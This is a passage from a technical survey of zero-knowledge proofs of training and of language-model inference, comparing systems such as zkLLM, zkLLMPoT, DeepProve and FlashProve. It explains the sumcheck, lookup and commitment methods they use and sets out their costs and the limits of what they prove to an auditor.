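Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023) defined the zero-knowledge proof of training in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, and built one for logistic regression. Their method is partly based on "MPC in the head", in which the prover simulates several parties running an MPC protocol, commits to what each party would see, and reveals the views of a few parties that the verifier picks at random. If the prover has cheated, some of the views will be inconsistent with each other. For 262,144 records with 1,024 features each, the prover needed about 70 minutes, not counting work it can do before the data exist, while ordinary training takes about one second. Most of the 70 minutes went on checks of the data, which the prover can reuse when it trains another model.

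In a summary of the paper, co-author Policharla (2024) gives the example of American health insurance, where the law allows premiums to depend on only five factors, including age, location and tobacco use. An insurer could prove that its training records contained no other factors. But location and age can reveal a good deal about a person's race and gender, so Policharla argues that an audit has to cover the entire training process.

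Kaizen, introduced by Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, extends such proofs to deep networks. It uses sumcheck to prove each training step and chains the proofs together, so that each new proof establishes that the latest step was correct and that the proof for all the earlier steps was valid. The auditor checks only the last proof, which is 1.36 megabytes and takes about a tenth of a second to verify, however long the training lasted. The prover's total work still grows with the number of steps. For a version of the image classifier VGG-11 with 10 million parameters and batches of 16 images, the first version of the paper reported 22 minutes per step. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) give a later figure of 882 seconds (about 15 minutes) in *zkLLMPoT*, which proves the outcome of training rather than each step.

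One pass through CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 small training images, takes 3,125 steps in batches of 16. At 882 seconds per step, proving one pass would take 32 days, and proving a training run of 100 passes would take almost nine years. Several machines could work on different steps at once, which would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation.

Later systems are faster, though they prove different kinds of training. *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) took 70 seconds to prove each training step of a 12-million-parameter recurrent network, an older type of language model.

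Some proofs of training concern privacy. Differential privacy limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. Formally, if two datasets *D* and *D′* differ in a single record, a training algorithm *A* must satisfy

Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* · Pr[*A*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

for every set *S* of possible results. Developers achieve this by capping each example's influence on the gradient and adding random noise. An auditor cannot confirm it from the finished model. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) proves that for any such algorithm there is another that looks the same to anyone who queries the model, but hands the dataset to whoever knows a secret key. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist.

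The auditor therefore has to check the training itself, including the noise. In *Confidential-DPproof* (Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues, 2024), the developer commits to a random number *k* before the auditor sends a random number *r*. Together, the two numbers determine all the randomness in the training, so the developer cannot pick favourable noise and the auditor cannot work out the noise and subtract it. Proving 225 training steps took about 100 hours. The resulting model had 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an *ε* of 0.55, but it was only a logistic regression on features that an existing public network had extracted from the images.

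*VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) proves private training for a network with 11.2 million parameters, taking 86 minutes for 20 batches on a single processor core. The protocol derives the randomness from the developer's own commitment, so no auditor has to be online. But the developer could then try several values of *k* and keep the one that gave the best model.

An auditor who is allowed to see the data and the weights can check the training by repeating it. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) deals with the rounding differences between graphics processors that would otherwise make the two runs diverge. Training and checking together took 6 seconds per step on a network larger than Kaizen's, but the developer has to trust the auditor with the data and weights.

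### Language models: fine-tuning and pretraining

Recent proofs of training for language models mostly cover fine-tuning by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For a matrix with 5,120 rows and columns, LoRA might train a 5,120 by 8 matrix and an 8 by 5,120 matrix and add their product to the original, which means training about 82,000 numbers instead of 26 million. The proof must still cover the forward and backward passes through the entire model, but not the gradients and updates for the original weights.

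Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, proved one such step on one training sample. On a single A100 graphics processor, this took from 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion parameters to 249 seconds for OPT-13B, which has 13 billion. The commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. Fine-tuning OPT-13B on 10,000 samples would therefore need about 93 days of proving on one processor. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports only 16.8 seconds for a step with 2,048 tokens, or 47 hours for 10,000 steps. At such speeds, a developer could prove a modest fine-tuning run, such as one that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests.

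Pretraining, which gives a language model most of its abilities, is far larger than fine-tuning. Ten trillion tokens make about 4.9 billion sequences of 2,048 tokens, the longest that OPT-13B accepts. At zkLoRA's rate of 803 seconds per sequence, the proof would take one A100 about 124,000 years. With 100,000 A100s, a developer could do the training in roughly a day but would need over a year to prove it. Proving many sequences together might reduce this time somewhat, but a full proof would also have to cover the updates that LoRA avoids, and leading models are much bigger than OPT-13B.

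### Whether the committed data are true and complete

Even a perfect proof of training shows only that the committed weights came from the committed records and the stated starting point. The developer cannot secretly add examples during training, because they would change the weights. But the proof does not cover what the developer does before it begins.

ZkAudit's image classifiers started as pretrained networks, so an audit that finds no problem in the 1,020 flower photographs used for fine-tuning doesn't show what the original training set contained. Any proof of fine-tuning has the same limitation.

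The developer can also alter the data before committing to them. A company could train one model on a novel, have that model write thousands of similar passages, and commit only to those passages as the training data for a second model. A search of the committed data would not find the novel, even though it had influenced the second model. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZkAudit does not protect against data poisoning, in which someone manipulates the training data to influence the model. Shamsabadi and colleagues also leave for future work a proof that nobody manipulated the data before the commitment.

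Finally, the records may be false or selective. A lender could invent loan histories, or leave out the women who repaid their loans, and the proof of training would still be valid. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues suggest also proving that the data came from a particular database and that the developer prepared them correctly, but the auditor then has to trust the database. It would help more if a credit bureau signed every loan record and published a commitment to the full list, because the lender could then prove that it had used exactly those records. This works where a trusted institution creates the records, but developers collect much of the text for language models from web pages, which carry no such signatures.

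## zkLLM and zkLLMPoT: proving a language model's score on an auditor's test

An auditor who cannot find out what data a language model was trained on can still test the finished model. In October 2026, Liang and colleagues set out a full protocol for such a test, zkLLMPoT. The "PoT" stands for "proof of training", but the protocol proves only a forward pass. It builds on zkLLM, which Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) presented as the first specialized zero-knowledge proof for large language models. zkLLM worked on models with up to 13 billion parameters. Both systems prove matrix products with sumcheck and almost everything else with lookup arguments.

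### Checking a matrix product without redoing it

Checking a matrix product takes far less work than computing it. Suppose the developer claims that *AB* = *C* for these matrices:

*A* = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], *B* = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], *C* = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

The auditor picks a vector, say *r* = (1, 2), and multiplies it by *B* to get (17, 23). Multiplying that by *A* gives (63, 143). The auditor then multiplies *C* by *r* and also gets (63, 143). If *C* is the true product, the two results agree for every *r*. If the developer had put 51 in place of 50, *Cr* would be (63, 145) and the check would fail.

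The vector *r* has to be random, and the developer must fix *C* before seeing it. A developer who knew that *r* would be (1, 2) could change the top row of *C* from (19, 22) to (21, 21), which still gives 63. When the auditor draws the entries of *r* at random from a field with *p* elements, a wrong row passes with probability at most 1/*p*.

Computing the product of two 5,120 × 5,120 matrices takes about 134 billion multiplications. The check takes three matrix-vector products, or about 79 million multiplications.

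### Sumcheck: the same idea with hidden matrices

In that check the auditor reads all three matrices, but in a language model *B* would hold the secret weights. Sumcheck lets the developer commit to the matrices without revealing them and prove only one value from each.

The method treats each matrix as a polynomial. If the rows and columns are numbered from 0, the entry of *A* in row *i* and column *k* is *A*(*i*, *k*) = 1 + 2*i* + *k*. Similarly, *B*(*k*, *j*) = 5 + 2*k* + *j* and *C*(*i*, *j*) = 19 + 24*i* + 3*j* + 4*ij*. A larger matrix needs one variable for each binary digit of its row and column numbers, so 8,192 columns take 13 variables. The polynomials also have values at points outside the matrix, such as *A*(2, 4) = 9.

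By the definition of a matrix product, *C*(*i*, *j*) = *A*(*i*, 0)·*B*(0, *j*) + *A*(*i*, 1)·*B*(1, *j*). Because both sides are polynomials of the same simple form, the equation also holds at the outside points. The proof then runs as follows:

1. The auditor picks a random point, say *i* = 2 and *j* = 3, and the developer states that *C*(2, 3) = 100.
2. The developer sends the polynomial *g*(*X*) = *A*(2, *X*)·*B*(*X*, 3), which works out as 40 + 18*X* + 2*X*².
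3. The auditor checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 40 + 60 = 100.
4. The auditor picks another random number, say *X* = 4, and computes *g*(4) = 144.
5. The developer proves from its commitments that *A*(2, 4) = 9 and *B*(4, 3) = 16, and the auditor checks that 9 × 16 = 144.

Choosing *j* = 3 has the same effect as multiplying by the vector (−2, 3), so the random point replaces the earlier *r*.

Suppose again that the developer has replaced 50 with 51. Then *C*(2, 3) becomes 106, and the developer needs a polynomial for which *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 106. It might send 40 + 18*X* + 8*X*², but this equals 240 at *X* = 4, while the committed matrices still give 144. The two values are very unlikely to match at a random *X*, because the field that zkLLM and zkLLMPoT use has about 2²⁵⁵ elements.

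When the sum has 5,120 terms instead of two, the developer pads it to 8,192 terms and repeats steps 2 to 4 thirteen times. Each round fixes one binary digit and halves the number of terms. The auditor receives thirteen short polynomials and never sees the matrices. The polynomials would still leak a little information about the weights, so the developer masks them with random polynomials.

Step 5 relies on a polynomial commitment, which lets the developer prove the value of a committed polynomial at any point. zkLLM uses a scheme called Hyrax. The developer arranges the weights in a roughly square grid and publishes one point on an elliptic curve for each row, with a random term that hides the row's contents. Adding these points gives a commitment to the sum of the rows, so the auditor can compute a commitment to any weighted combination of rows. The developer then has to prove only one weighted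 sum of the entries in that combined row. The commitment for a model with 13 billion parameters takes up 11 megabytes, while the weights would fill about 26 gigabytes in the usual 16-bit format.

The auditor doesn't have to be online to send the random numbers. In *zkGPT*, for example, the developer can use the Fiat–Shamir transformation, which derives each number from a hash of everything the developer has sent so far. The developer cannot predict the hash before fixing its messages. Anyone can check the finished proof later.

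### Lookup arguments for softmax, normalization and activations

When the inputs are whole numbers, the two sides can write out an activation function such as SiLU as a public table. The developer must then prove that every input-output pair in its computation appears in the table, without revealing which pairs it used.

To prove this, the developer first merges each pair (*x*, *y*) into a single number *x* + *αy*, where *α* is random, and does the same for the table. It also commits to a count *mⱼ* of how often each table entry *tⱼ* occurs among its own values *sᵢ*. The auditor then picks a random *β*, and the developer proves that

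Σᵢ 1/(*β* + *sᵢ*) = Σⱼ *mⱼ*/(*β* + *tⱼ*)

Suppose the table contains 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the developer's values are 1, 3 and 1. The counts are 0, 2, 0 and 1. At *β* = 1, the left side is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/2 = 1.25, and the right side is 2/2 + 1/4 = 1.25. If the developer had used a 5, the left side would contain a term 1/(*β* + 5) that no counts could produce on the right, and the two sides would agree only for a few choices of *β*. Both sides are long sums, so sumcheck can prove them. Sun and colleagues designed their version, tlookup, to run in parallel on a graphics processor, whereas earlier lookup arguments mostly worked in sequence.

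The tables must stay small. After a matrix product, the system must return each number to its original scale before applying the activation function. If the scale is 65,536 and the reduced number can take 65,536 values, a single table for both steps would need about 4.3 billion entries. zkLLM instead uses one table for the remainder and another for the reduced number, with 131,072 entries in total.

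Softmax is harder because its result depends on a whole row of scores and its exponentials cover a huge range of inputs. zkLLM splits each input into digits and uses the rule that *e*^(*a*+*b*) = *e*^*a* · *e*^*b*. In decimal digits, *e*^(−3.47) is *e*^(−3) · *e*^(−0.4) · *e*^(−0.07), so three tables with ten entries each can replace one with a thousand. zkLLM uses five digits, each from 0 to 65,535. The three lowest contribute so little that their exponentials round to 1, so the developer only has to prove that they are in range.

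Softmax also divides every exponential by the sum of its row. zkLLM avoids the division by first subtracting a number from all the scores. For scores of 1 and 2, that number is ln(*e* + *e*²), or about 2.313. The scores become −1.313 and −0.313, and their exponentials are 0.269 and 0.731, which already add up to 1. The developer supplies the number without proving how it was calculated, and the proof checks only that each row's exponentials add up to 1. Because rounding prevents an exact match, the check allows some tolerance, so slightly different numbers could pass. Sun and colleagues put the total error at about 1%, which they compare to the rounding error of half-precision floating point.

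Normalization requires the inverse of a square root, but only once for each token. The developer proves the sum of squares by sumcheck, scales it down and looks up the inverse root in a table. *zkGPT* treats square roots much like rounding. The developer supplies the answer, and a range check confirms it. For example, to prove that 7 is the square root of 50 to the nearest whole number, the developer only has to show that 4 × 50 lies between 13² and 15². Earlier systems used hundreds or thousands of arithmetic steps to imitate such operations.

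### Chaining the layers from output to input

A proof for a whole model has to join these pieces together. It works backwards from the output, because sumcheck starts with a claim about a result and ends with claims about what went into it. The auditor begins with the model's stated output. Sumcheck on the last layer replaces the claim about that output with claims about the layer's weights and input. The auditor checks the claim about the weights against the commitment. The layer's input is the previous layer's output, so the developer repeats the procedure for that layer, and so on back to the first. The last remaining claim is about the test questions, and the auditor can check it directly because they have the questions.

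The auditor must also confirm that the value one layer's proof leaves open is the same value the next proof starts from. Otherwise, the developer could prove every layer correctly for a different input.

If the stated output is false, then at each layer either the random checks miss the error or the developer is left with another false claim to prove. If no check misses the error, the developer eventually has to make a false claim about the committed weights or the auditor's questions, which the verifier rejects. Liang and colleagues count 1,926 sumcheck and lookup arguments in a proof for OPT-1.3B, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The total chance that a false claim passes any of them is below 2⁻²⁰⁹. The commitments are weaker because they depend on the difficulty of an elliptic-curve problem, and they limit the whole proof to about 127 bits of security.

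### zkLLM, zkGPT and DeepProve

| System | Model (parameters) | Hardware | Tokens | Time to prove | Time to check | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama 2 (13 billion) | One A100 graphics processor | 2,048 | 803 seconds | 3.95 seconds | 188 kB |
| zkGPT, 2025 | GPT-2 (124 million) | 16-core server | 32 | 21.8 seconds | 0.35 seconds | 101 kB |
| DeepProve, 2026 | GPT-2 (124 million) | 24-core server | 512 | 7.6 minutes | 1.3 seconds | 10.7 MiB |
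| DeepProve, 2026 | Gemma 3 (270 million) | 24-core server | 512 | 19 minutes | 4.3 seconds | 27 MiB |

zkLLM also needed 986 seconds to commit to the 13-billion-parameter model, but a developer does this only once. The system fits in 23 gigabytes of graphics memory. Its whole-number arithmetic barely affected the model's predictions: perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 6.520 to 6.528. On the same hardware, zkLLM was about 50 times as fast as zkML, an earlier system that ran out of memory on anything larger than the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2.

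Other researchers have obtained quite different times from zkLLM's public code. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, Sun and colleagues reported 620 seconds, while *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives 388 seconds. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) used a revised version of the code and a slower type of A100. They measured 47.8 seconds for a single layer, so all 32 would take about 25 minutes.

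More seriously, Xia and colleagues also found that the proof in the revised code does not depend on the values of the weights, so it still passes after someone alters them. They describe this as a limitation of the code, and it does not affect the protocol in the paper. But an auditor who relied on that code could accept a score that the committed model never achieved.

zkGPT runs on an ordinary server without a graphics processor. An earlier system, ZKML, took 67 minutes for the same model. Qu and colleagues ran zkLLM on it too, and it took 15.8 seconds on an A100, a chip with about 30 times the peak computing power of their server. Much of zkGPT's speed comes from two changes. It merges neighbouring rounding steps, which nearly halves the number of range checks in the normalization and activation functions. It also has the developer commit to all the intermediate results at the start, so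 that the proofs for different layers can run side by side. Qu and colleagues do not state how many tokens their proof covers; Xia and colleagues infer 32 from the size of the matrices.

Both zkLLM and zkGPT prove a single forward pass. That is enough to score an existing text, but generating an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 passes, each over a slightly longer text. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) avoids proving each pass separately. Once the answer is complete, a single pass over the whole text produces the scores for every position, because each position draws only on earlier ones. The developer proves that pass, then proves that each token in the answer had the highest score at its position. This works when the model always picks the most likely token. Many products choose at random among several likely tokens, so an auditor would have to ask the developer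 either to turn that off or to prove the random choice as well.

Gailly and colleagues report peak speeds of 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, and up to 1,855 when many machines share the work. The table gives the slower figures from the project's code page, Lagrange Labs' *DeepProve*. Xia and colleagues measured 57 tokens per minute for Gemma 3, close to the 64 the developers had reported. But the figure of 57 leaves out the time spent running the whole-number model before the proof can start. With this included, 512 tokens took 27 minutes.

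Proving is disproportionately slow for short texts. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured 104 seconds for 16 tokens of GPT-2 with DeepProve, or about nine tokens per minute. Memory is the main obstacle to larger models. In Xia and colleagues' tests, a proof for 1,024 tokens of Gemma 3 used 260 gigabytes of memory, and Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters failed in every configuration they tried, although Lagrange Labs lists Llama 2 among the models that work.

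Gailly and colleagues call DeepProve the first system for complete language-model inference. They describe zkGPT as a partial implementation and say that zkLLM covers only specific components such as softmax. But Sun and colleagues present their zkLLM timings as covering the entire inference process. Xia and colleagues' discovery about the weights partly supports the narrower description of zkLLM, at least for the public code. Work on completeness and reuse has continued in newer systems such as *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), which builds proofs from a library of standard operations that can be recombined for different models.

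### zkLLMPoT: the steps of an audit

zkLLMPoT puts such a proof inside an agreed procedure. Both sides know the model's architecture. The audit then proceeds as follows:

1. The auditor chooses an objective, which is a formula that turns the model's outputs into one number, and announces the range of values that will count as a pass.
2. The developer fixes the exact computation to be proved, including the objective, and sends a commitment to the weights.
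3. The auditor reveals the test. The developer can no longer fit the weights to it.
4. The developer runs the committed model on the test and calculates the result. It sends commitments to the result and to the intermediate values of every layer.
5. The developer proves each layer, from the last to the first.
6. The auditor checks the proofs and the links between them, and recalculates the public lookup tables. A developer who could choose the tables could also choose the activation function.
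7. The auditor accepts if every check succeeds and the result lies in the announced range.

The auditor learns the result but not the weights or the intermediate values. Liang and colleagues assume a malicious developer and a semi-honest auditor.

The standard objective is the loss that developers minimize in training. The model assigns a probability to each token in a text, given the tokens before it, and the loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the loss is 0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22 = 2.30. If it gave every token a probability of 1, the loss would be 0. The auditor can restrict the sum to certain tokens, such as those in the answer to a question. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the auditor can calculate it from the proved value.

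By changing the objective or the test, the auditor can ask about several properties:

| Property | What the developer proves |
|---|---|
| Capability | The loss on the correct answers to a set of questions |
| Fairness | The difference between the losses on two sets of text, such as texts about two groups of people |
| Memorization | The loss on one particular passage; a very low value suggests that the model trained on it |
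| Refusal | The loss on a set of refusals, or a score calculated from the model's outputs by a public formula |

The developer can also commit to an earlier version of the model and prove that the new version has a lower loss. Only the final calculation changes, so the same commitment to the weights works for all of these audits.

### How well a loss answers the auditor's question

A loss is convenient to prove because it needs only one forward pass over a fixed text, but it can differ from the score a developer would advertise. On a test of ten questions with two options each, a model that gives the right option a probability of 0.51 every time answers all ten correctly and has an average loss of 0.67. Another model gives the right option a probability of 0.99 on eight questions and 0.3 on the other two. It answers only 80% correctly but has a lower average loss, 0.25. To verify a claim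 of 90% accuracy, the auditor would need an objective that counts correct answers. That requires a proof of which option has the highest score, a step DeepProve already includes.

The refusal objective has a similar weakness. A low loss on the sentence "I can't help with that" shows the model is likely to use those words after a dangerous request. A model could score well by beginning with that sentence and then giving the instructions anyway, while one that refuses in other words would score badly. To find out what a model would do, the auditor needs a proof of the answers it generates. DeepProve can provide one, but it takes much more computation per parameter.

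To test for memorization or bias, the auditor needs something to compare the loss with. A model may predict a famous speech almost perfectly because thousands of websites quote it, so a low loss on the speech doesn't show that a particular book containing it was in the training data. Texts about one group may also be harder to predict for reasons unrelated to bias. Sentences that differ only in a name or pronoun would make a fairer comparison than separate collections of texts about each group.

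The objective works best for showing that training achieved what the developer says it did, which is the purpose that gave the system its name. In published experiments that Liang and colleagues cite, further training on biomedical text reduced the loss on new biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99, and further training on computer-science papers reduced the loss from 1.63 to 1.34. These reductions are much larger than the rounding errors of the whole-number model, but the auditor still has to calibrate the pass range for each new task.

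### What the timings cover

Liang and colleagues estimate the following costs for a text of 512 tokens on one A100:

| Model | Commitment (once) | Time to prove | Time to check | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 175 seconds | 58.8 seconds | 0.43 seconds | 17.0 MiB |
| Llama-1.1B | 138 seconds | 53.2 seconds | 0.42 seconds | 17.3 MiB |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 206 seconds | 42.4 seconds | 0.42 seconds | 19.9 MiB |
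| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 171 seconds | 41.0 seconds | 0.41 seconds | 16.9 MiB |

The estimated proving time for a model with 13 billion parameters is 131 seconds. That model is 104 times the size of the smallest, which has 125 million parameters, but its proving time is only 8.3 times as long. Commitment time grows almost in proportion to size, at 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, so committing to a 13-billion-parameter model would take about half an hour.

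Liang and colleagues estimated these times without running a complete proof of a trained model's loss on a real test. They timed individual operations on synthetic numbers, using matrices with the same dimensions as those in the public models, then multiplied each time by the number of such operations in a model and added the results. They measured every size of weight matrix directly, but interpolated the times for the nonlinear functions from measurements at other sizes and fitted part of the time for opening the commitments. The totals cover the main operations of the network, so Liang and colleagues describe them as times for "the covered operators".

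Adding up separate measurements can miss delays from moving data between steps or running short of memory. When Xia and colleagues tested zkLLM, they found that improvements to single steps often cancelled out in the whole program. Testing with synthetic numbers also cannot establish whether the whole-number model predicts text as well as the original, although zkLLM's small change in perplexity suggests that it can. The estimates are plausible, since zkLLM took 803 seconds for four times as many tokens on similar hardware, but a developer planning an audit should allow more time than they predict.

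Softmax accounts for 56 to 64% of the proving time in the four smaller models. Multiplying by all the weight matrices takes only 4 to 6 seconds. Attention calculates its scores separately in each of several parallel units called heads. With 32 heads and 512 tokens, OPT-1.3B has about 8.4 million scores per layer (32 × 512 × 512), and each score needs several lookups. Qwen2.5-1.5B is slightly larger but has only 12 heads and takes less time to prove.

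The number of attention scores grows with the square of the text's length, so a text of 2,048 tokens has 16 times as many as one of 512. This makes zkLLMPoT better suited to many short questions than to long documents. If each proof covers five questions of about 100 tokens, a test with 1,000 questions needs 200 proofs. At 131 seconds per proof, one A100 would take a little over seven hours for a 13-billion-parameter model, and several processors could share the work. Newer provers are much faster. Solberg calculates that Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token, though partly because it runs on a newer processor and does not hide the weights.

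## FlashProve: proofs for a model of 400 billion parameters

Leading developers sell models with far more than the 13 billion parameters that zkLLM could handle, and in February 2026 Pal and colleagues still considered zero-knowledge proofs infeasible for large models. Nine months later, Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prover that it had tested on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's open-weight model with 400.7 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that each response came from that model. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built the system with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, a company that develops cryptographic proofs.

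### What the proof covers

Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture of experts. In many of its layers, 128 feed-forward blocks called experts replace the usual single block, and a small router network selects which of them each token goes through. Each token therefore uses only 16.15 billion of the 400.7 billion parameters, and the proving work grows mainly with the smaller number. The proof must also cover the routing, because a developer who could pick the experts freely could change the answer without changing any weights.

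The developer commits to all the weights once, which takes about 39 minutes. According to Solberg, each proof then covers a window of 1,024 tokens and, by default, checks only the next token. The proof shows, without revealing the weights, that the committed weights give that token the highest score when run on that window.

Anthropic used a version of the model that a third party had compressed to 4 bits per weight. FlashProve converts that version into an integer model, with lookup tables for the nonlinear steps. The integer model's top token differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% or 9.4% of positions, depending on the text.

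At 4 bits each, the weights fill about 200 gigabytes. The H100 graphics processor that Anthropic used has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the prover keeps the weights in the computer's main memory and sends them to the processor in layer-sized segments. Solberg puts the main memory the prover needs at about 260 gigabytes, while Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts it at about 290.

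### Hashes in place of elliptic curves

zkLLM works with numbers of about 255 bits and commits to the weights with points on an elliptic curve. Both choices are slow. A 255-bit number takes up four 64-bit machine words, so multiplying two of them the simple way takes 16 smaller multiplications. FlashProve uses the Goldilocks field, whose prime is 2⁶⁴ − 2³² + 1, so each element fits in one word. The field still leaves plenty of room for the large sums that come close to wrapping around in Sable's 31-bit field.

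FlashProve's commitments combine two older tools. The first is a Reed–Solomon code, which treats the data as a polynomial and lists its values at more points than are needed to determine it. The numbers 3 and 5, for example, define the line 3 + 2*x*, whose values at the points 0 to 7 are 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15 and 17. If the developer changes the 5 to a 6, the line becomes 3 + 3*x* and seven of the eight values change, so checking one value at random would detect the change seven times out of eight. Without the code, an auditor would detect the change only by checking the number that had changed.

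The developer commits to the long list of values with the second tool, a Merkle tree. The developer hashes each value, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash remains. To reveal one value from a list of a million, the developer sends it with 20 hashes, which the auditor uses to recompute the final hash. A dishonest developer might commit to a list that doesn't come from any polynomial, so the proof also includes a proximity test, which uses random checks to show that the list is at least close to one that does.

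Like other hash-based systems, FlashProve resists quantum computers but produces larger proofs. Each proof is 18.8 megabytes, about 100 times the size of zkLLM's, because it contains many revealed values and their hashes.

Revealed values can also leak the weights, as they do in Sable. The usual remedy is to mix random numbers into the polynomial. Suppose the developer hides a weight of 3 in the line 3 + 4*x*, where the 4 is random, and never reveals the value at 0. The value at 1 is 7, which alone gives no information about the weight. But anyone who also learns that the value at 2 is 11 can calculate the weight as 2 × 7 − 11 = 3. Adding more random numbers lets the developer safely reveal more values, but any fixed number of them protects only a limited number of values.

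A FlashProve commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs, according to Solberg. At 24 requests per batch, that is about 16.5 million requests. One H100 would need almost five years to process them, so the limit hardly matters for a safety test. But a company that wanted to prove every reply to its customers could use up a commitment in days. It would then need a new one, and the auditor would need evidence that the new commitment contained the same weights.

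### A machine-checked protocol and tested programs

Anthropic's AI model, Claude, helped build FlashProve. Claude's choices can be hard to audit, so the team wrote the main security guarantees as proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*). These proofs cover the protocol's completeness, soundness and zero knowledge.

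FlashProve comes with two verifiers. One is written in Lean and is slow, but it is proved in Lean to accept only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The other, written in C++, is for everyday use. The two agreed on every test proof, and an auditor who distrusts the C++ program can run the Lean verifier on some or all of the proofs. Pogorelec notes that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

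No formal proof covers the prover, which is a greater risk for the developer than for the auditor. A faulty prover cannot make a sound verifier accept a false result, but it could leak the weights, for example by generating its random numbers badly. The auditor depends on the verifier, and Lean can rule out the kind of error that Xia and colleagues found in zkLLM's public code, which accepted proofs after someone had altered the weights.

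### Speed, and what the overhead compares

The prover is much faster when it handles many requests together. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, gives its speed on one H100 with 24 processor cores for three batch sizes, from which the times below follow:

| Requests in the batch | Tokens per second | Time for the batch | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.41 | 59 seconds | 59 seconds |
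| 24 | 111.23 | 221 seconds | 9.2 seconds |
| 64 | 123.31 | 531 seconds | 8.3 seconds |

The largest batch does not run reliably on a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Checking a proof takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on one, so an auditor with many proofs can save time by checking them in parallel, one per thread.

Song puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times that of ordinary prefill, and Pogorelec gives 72 to 94. Prefill is the stage in which a language model reads its prompt. The model processes all the prompt's tokens together, which takes much less time per token than writing a reply one token at a time. Anthropic measured ordinary prefill on eight H100s running an 8-bit version of Llama 4 Maverick, and compared the processor time per token. The ratios imply that each H100 processed roughly 8,000 to 10,500 tokens per second, against 111 for the prover.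 The ratio is highest at the heaviest load tested, when ordinary prefill is most efficient.

Solberg's figure for Sable, 41 to 50 times without zero knowledge, looks better partly because its baseline is Solberg's own whole-number engine, which took 2.7 times as long as an ordinary 8-bit engine to read a batch of prompts.

### What one token per window is worth to an auditor

A multiple-choice test needs only one token per window, because the answer can be a single letter. If an auditor has 1,000 questions and each gets its own window, the developer needs 42 batches, which take about 2.6 hours on one H100 after the 39 minutes for the commitment. Reading the same number of tokens without a proof would take about two minutes of processor time. The proofs total 18.8 gigabytes, and a machine that checks 24 at a time could finish in about 15 minutes.

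To prove that every token in a 500-token answer had the model's highest score, the default method needs 500 windows, which take 77 minutes at 9.2 seconds each. FlashProve's optional mode checks every token of a stored reply, but Solberg describes its criterion as looser than greedy choice, so some tokens can pass without having had the highest score. FlashProve does not check random sampling. The question and answer together must also fit within 1,024 tokens, which excludes long documents and most work by AI agents.

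FlashProve does not check why a reply ended either. If a provider cuts a reply short, the proof of the shortened reply still passes. In a test of dangerous requests, a developer could stop the model after a harmless opening sentence and produce a valid proof of that sentence. An auditor can guard against this by requiring the reply to end with the model's end-of-reply token, provided the proof covers it.

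These limits may not be permanent, and Anthropic describes the work as "intermediate progress". But Сизов (2026) states in a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*, that neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy it.

### Attestable's faster but unpublished system

The start-up Attestable reported similar speeds before FlashProve did. On 11 August 2026, it announced $20 million in funding and claimed to have solved the problem of practical zero-knowledge proofs. Its technical post gives results for the 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 on one H100. The prover handled 53 tokens per second for a single text of about 16,000 tokens, and 77 for four texts of about 4,000 each. The proofs took up 4.35 to 7.92 MiB, and a processor checked them in 157 to 648 milliseconds.

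If these figures hold up, an auditor could use texts 16 times as long as FlashProve allows, with proofs less than half the size. Attestable also reports proving the nonlinear operations in floating point and converting only the matrix products to 8-bit whole numbers, which should keep the proved model closer to the original.

However, noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a review of the published evidence, points out that by 12 August Attestable had not named its proof system, released a soundness analysis, or published anything that would let outsiders repeat the measurements, which the company calls "alpha results". An auditor cannot use such a prover on trust, as a developer might, because a dishonest developer needs only one false statement that the verifier accepts. Without a description of the protocol, nobody outside the company can judge how hard it is to find one.

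### The fall in cost from 2024 to 2026

Dividing proving time by the number of parameters and tokens gives a rough way to compare systems. By this calculation, zkLLM takes 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter and token for its largest model. FlashProve takes 0.56 picoseconds, based on 111.23 tokens per second and 16.15 billion active parameters.

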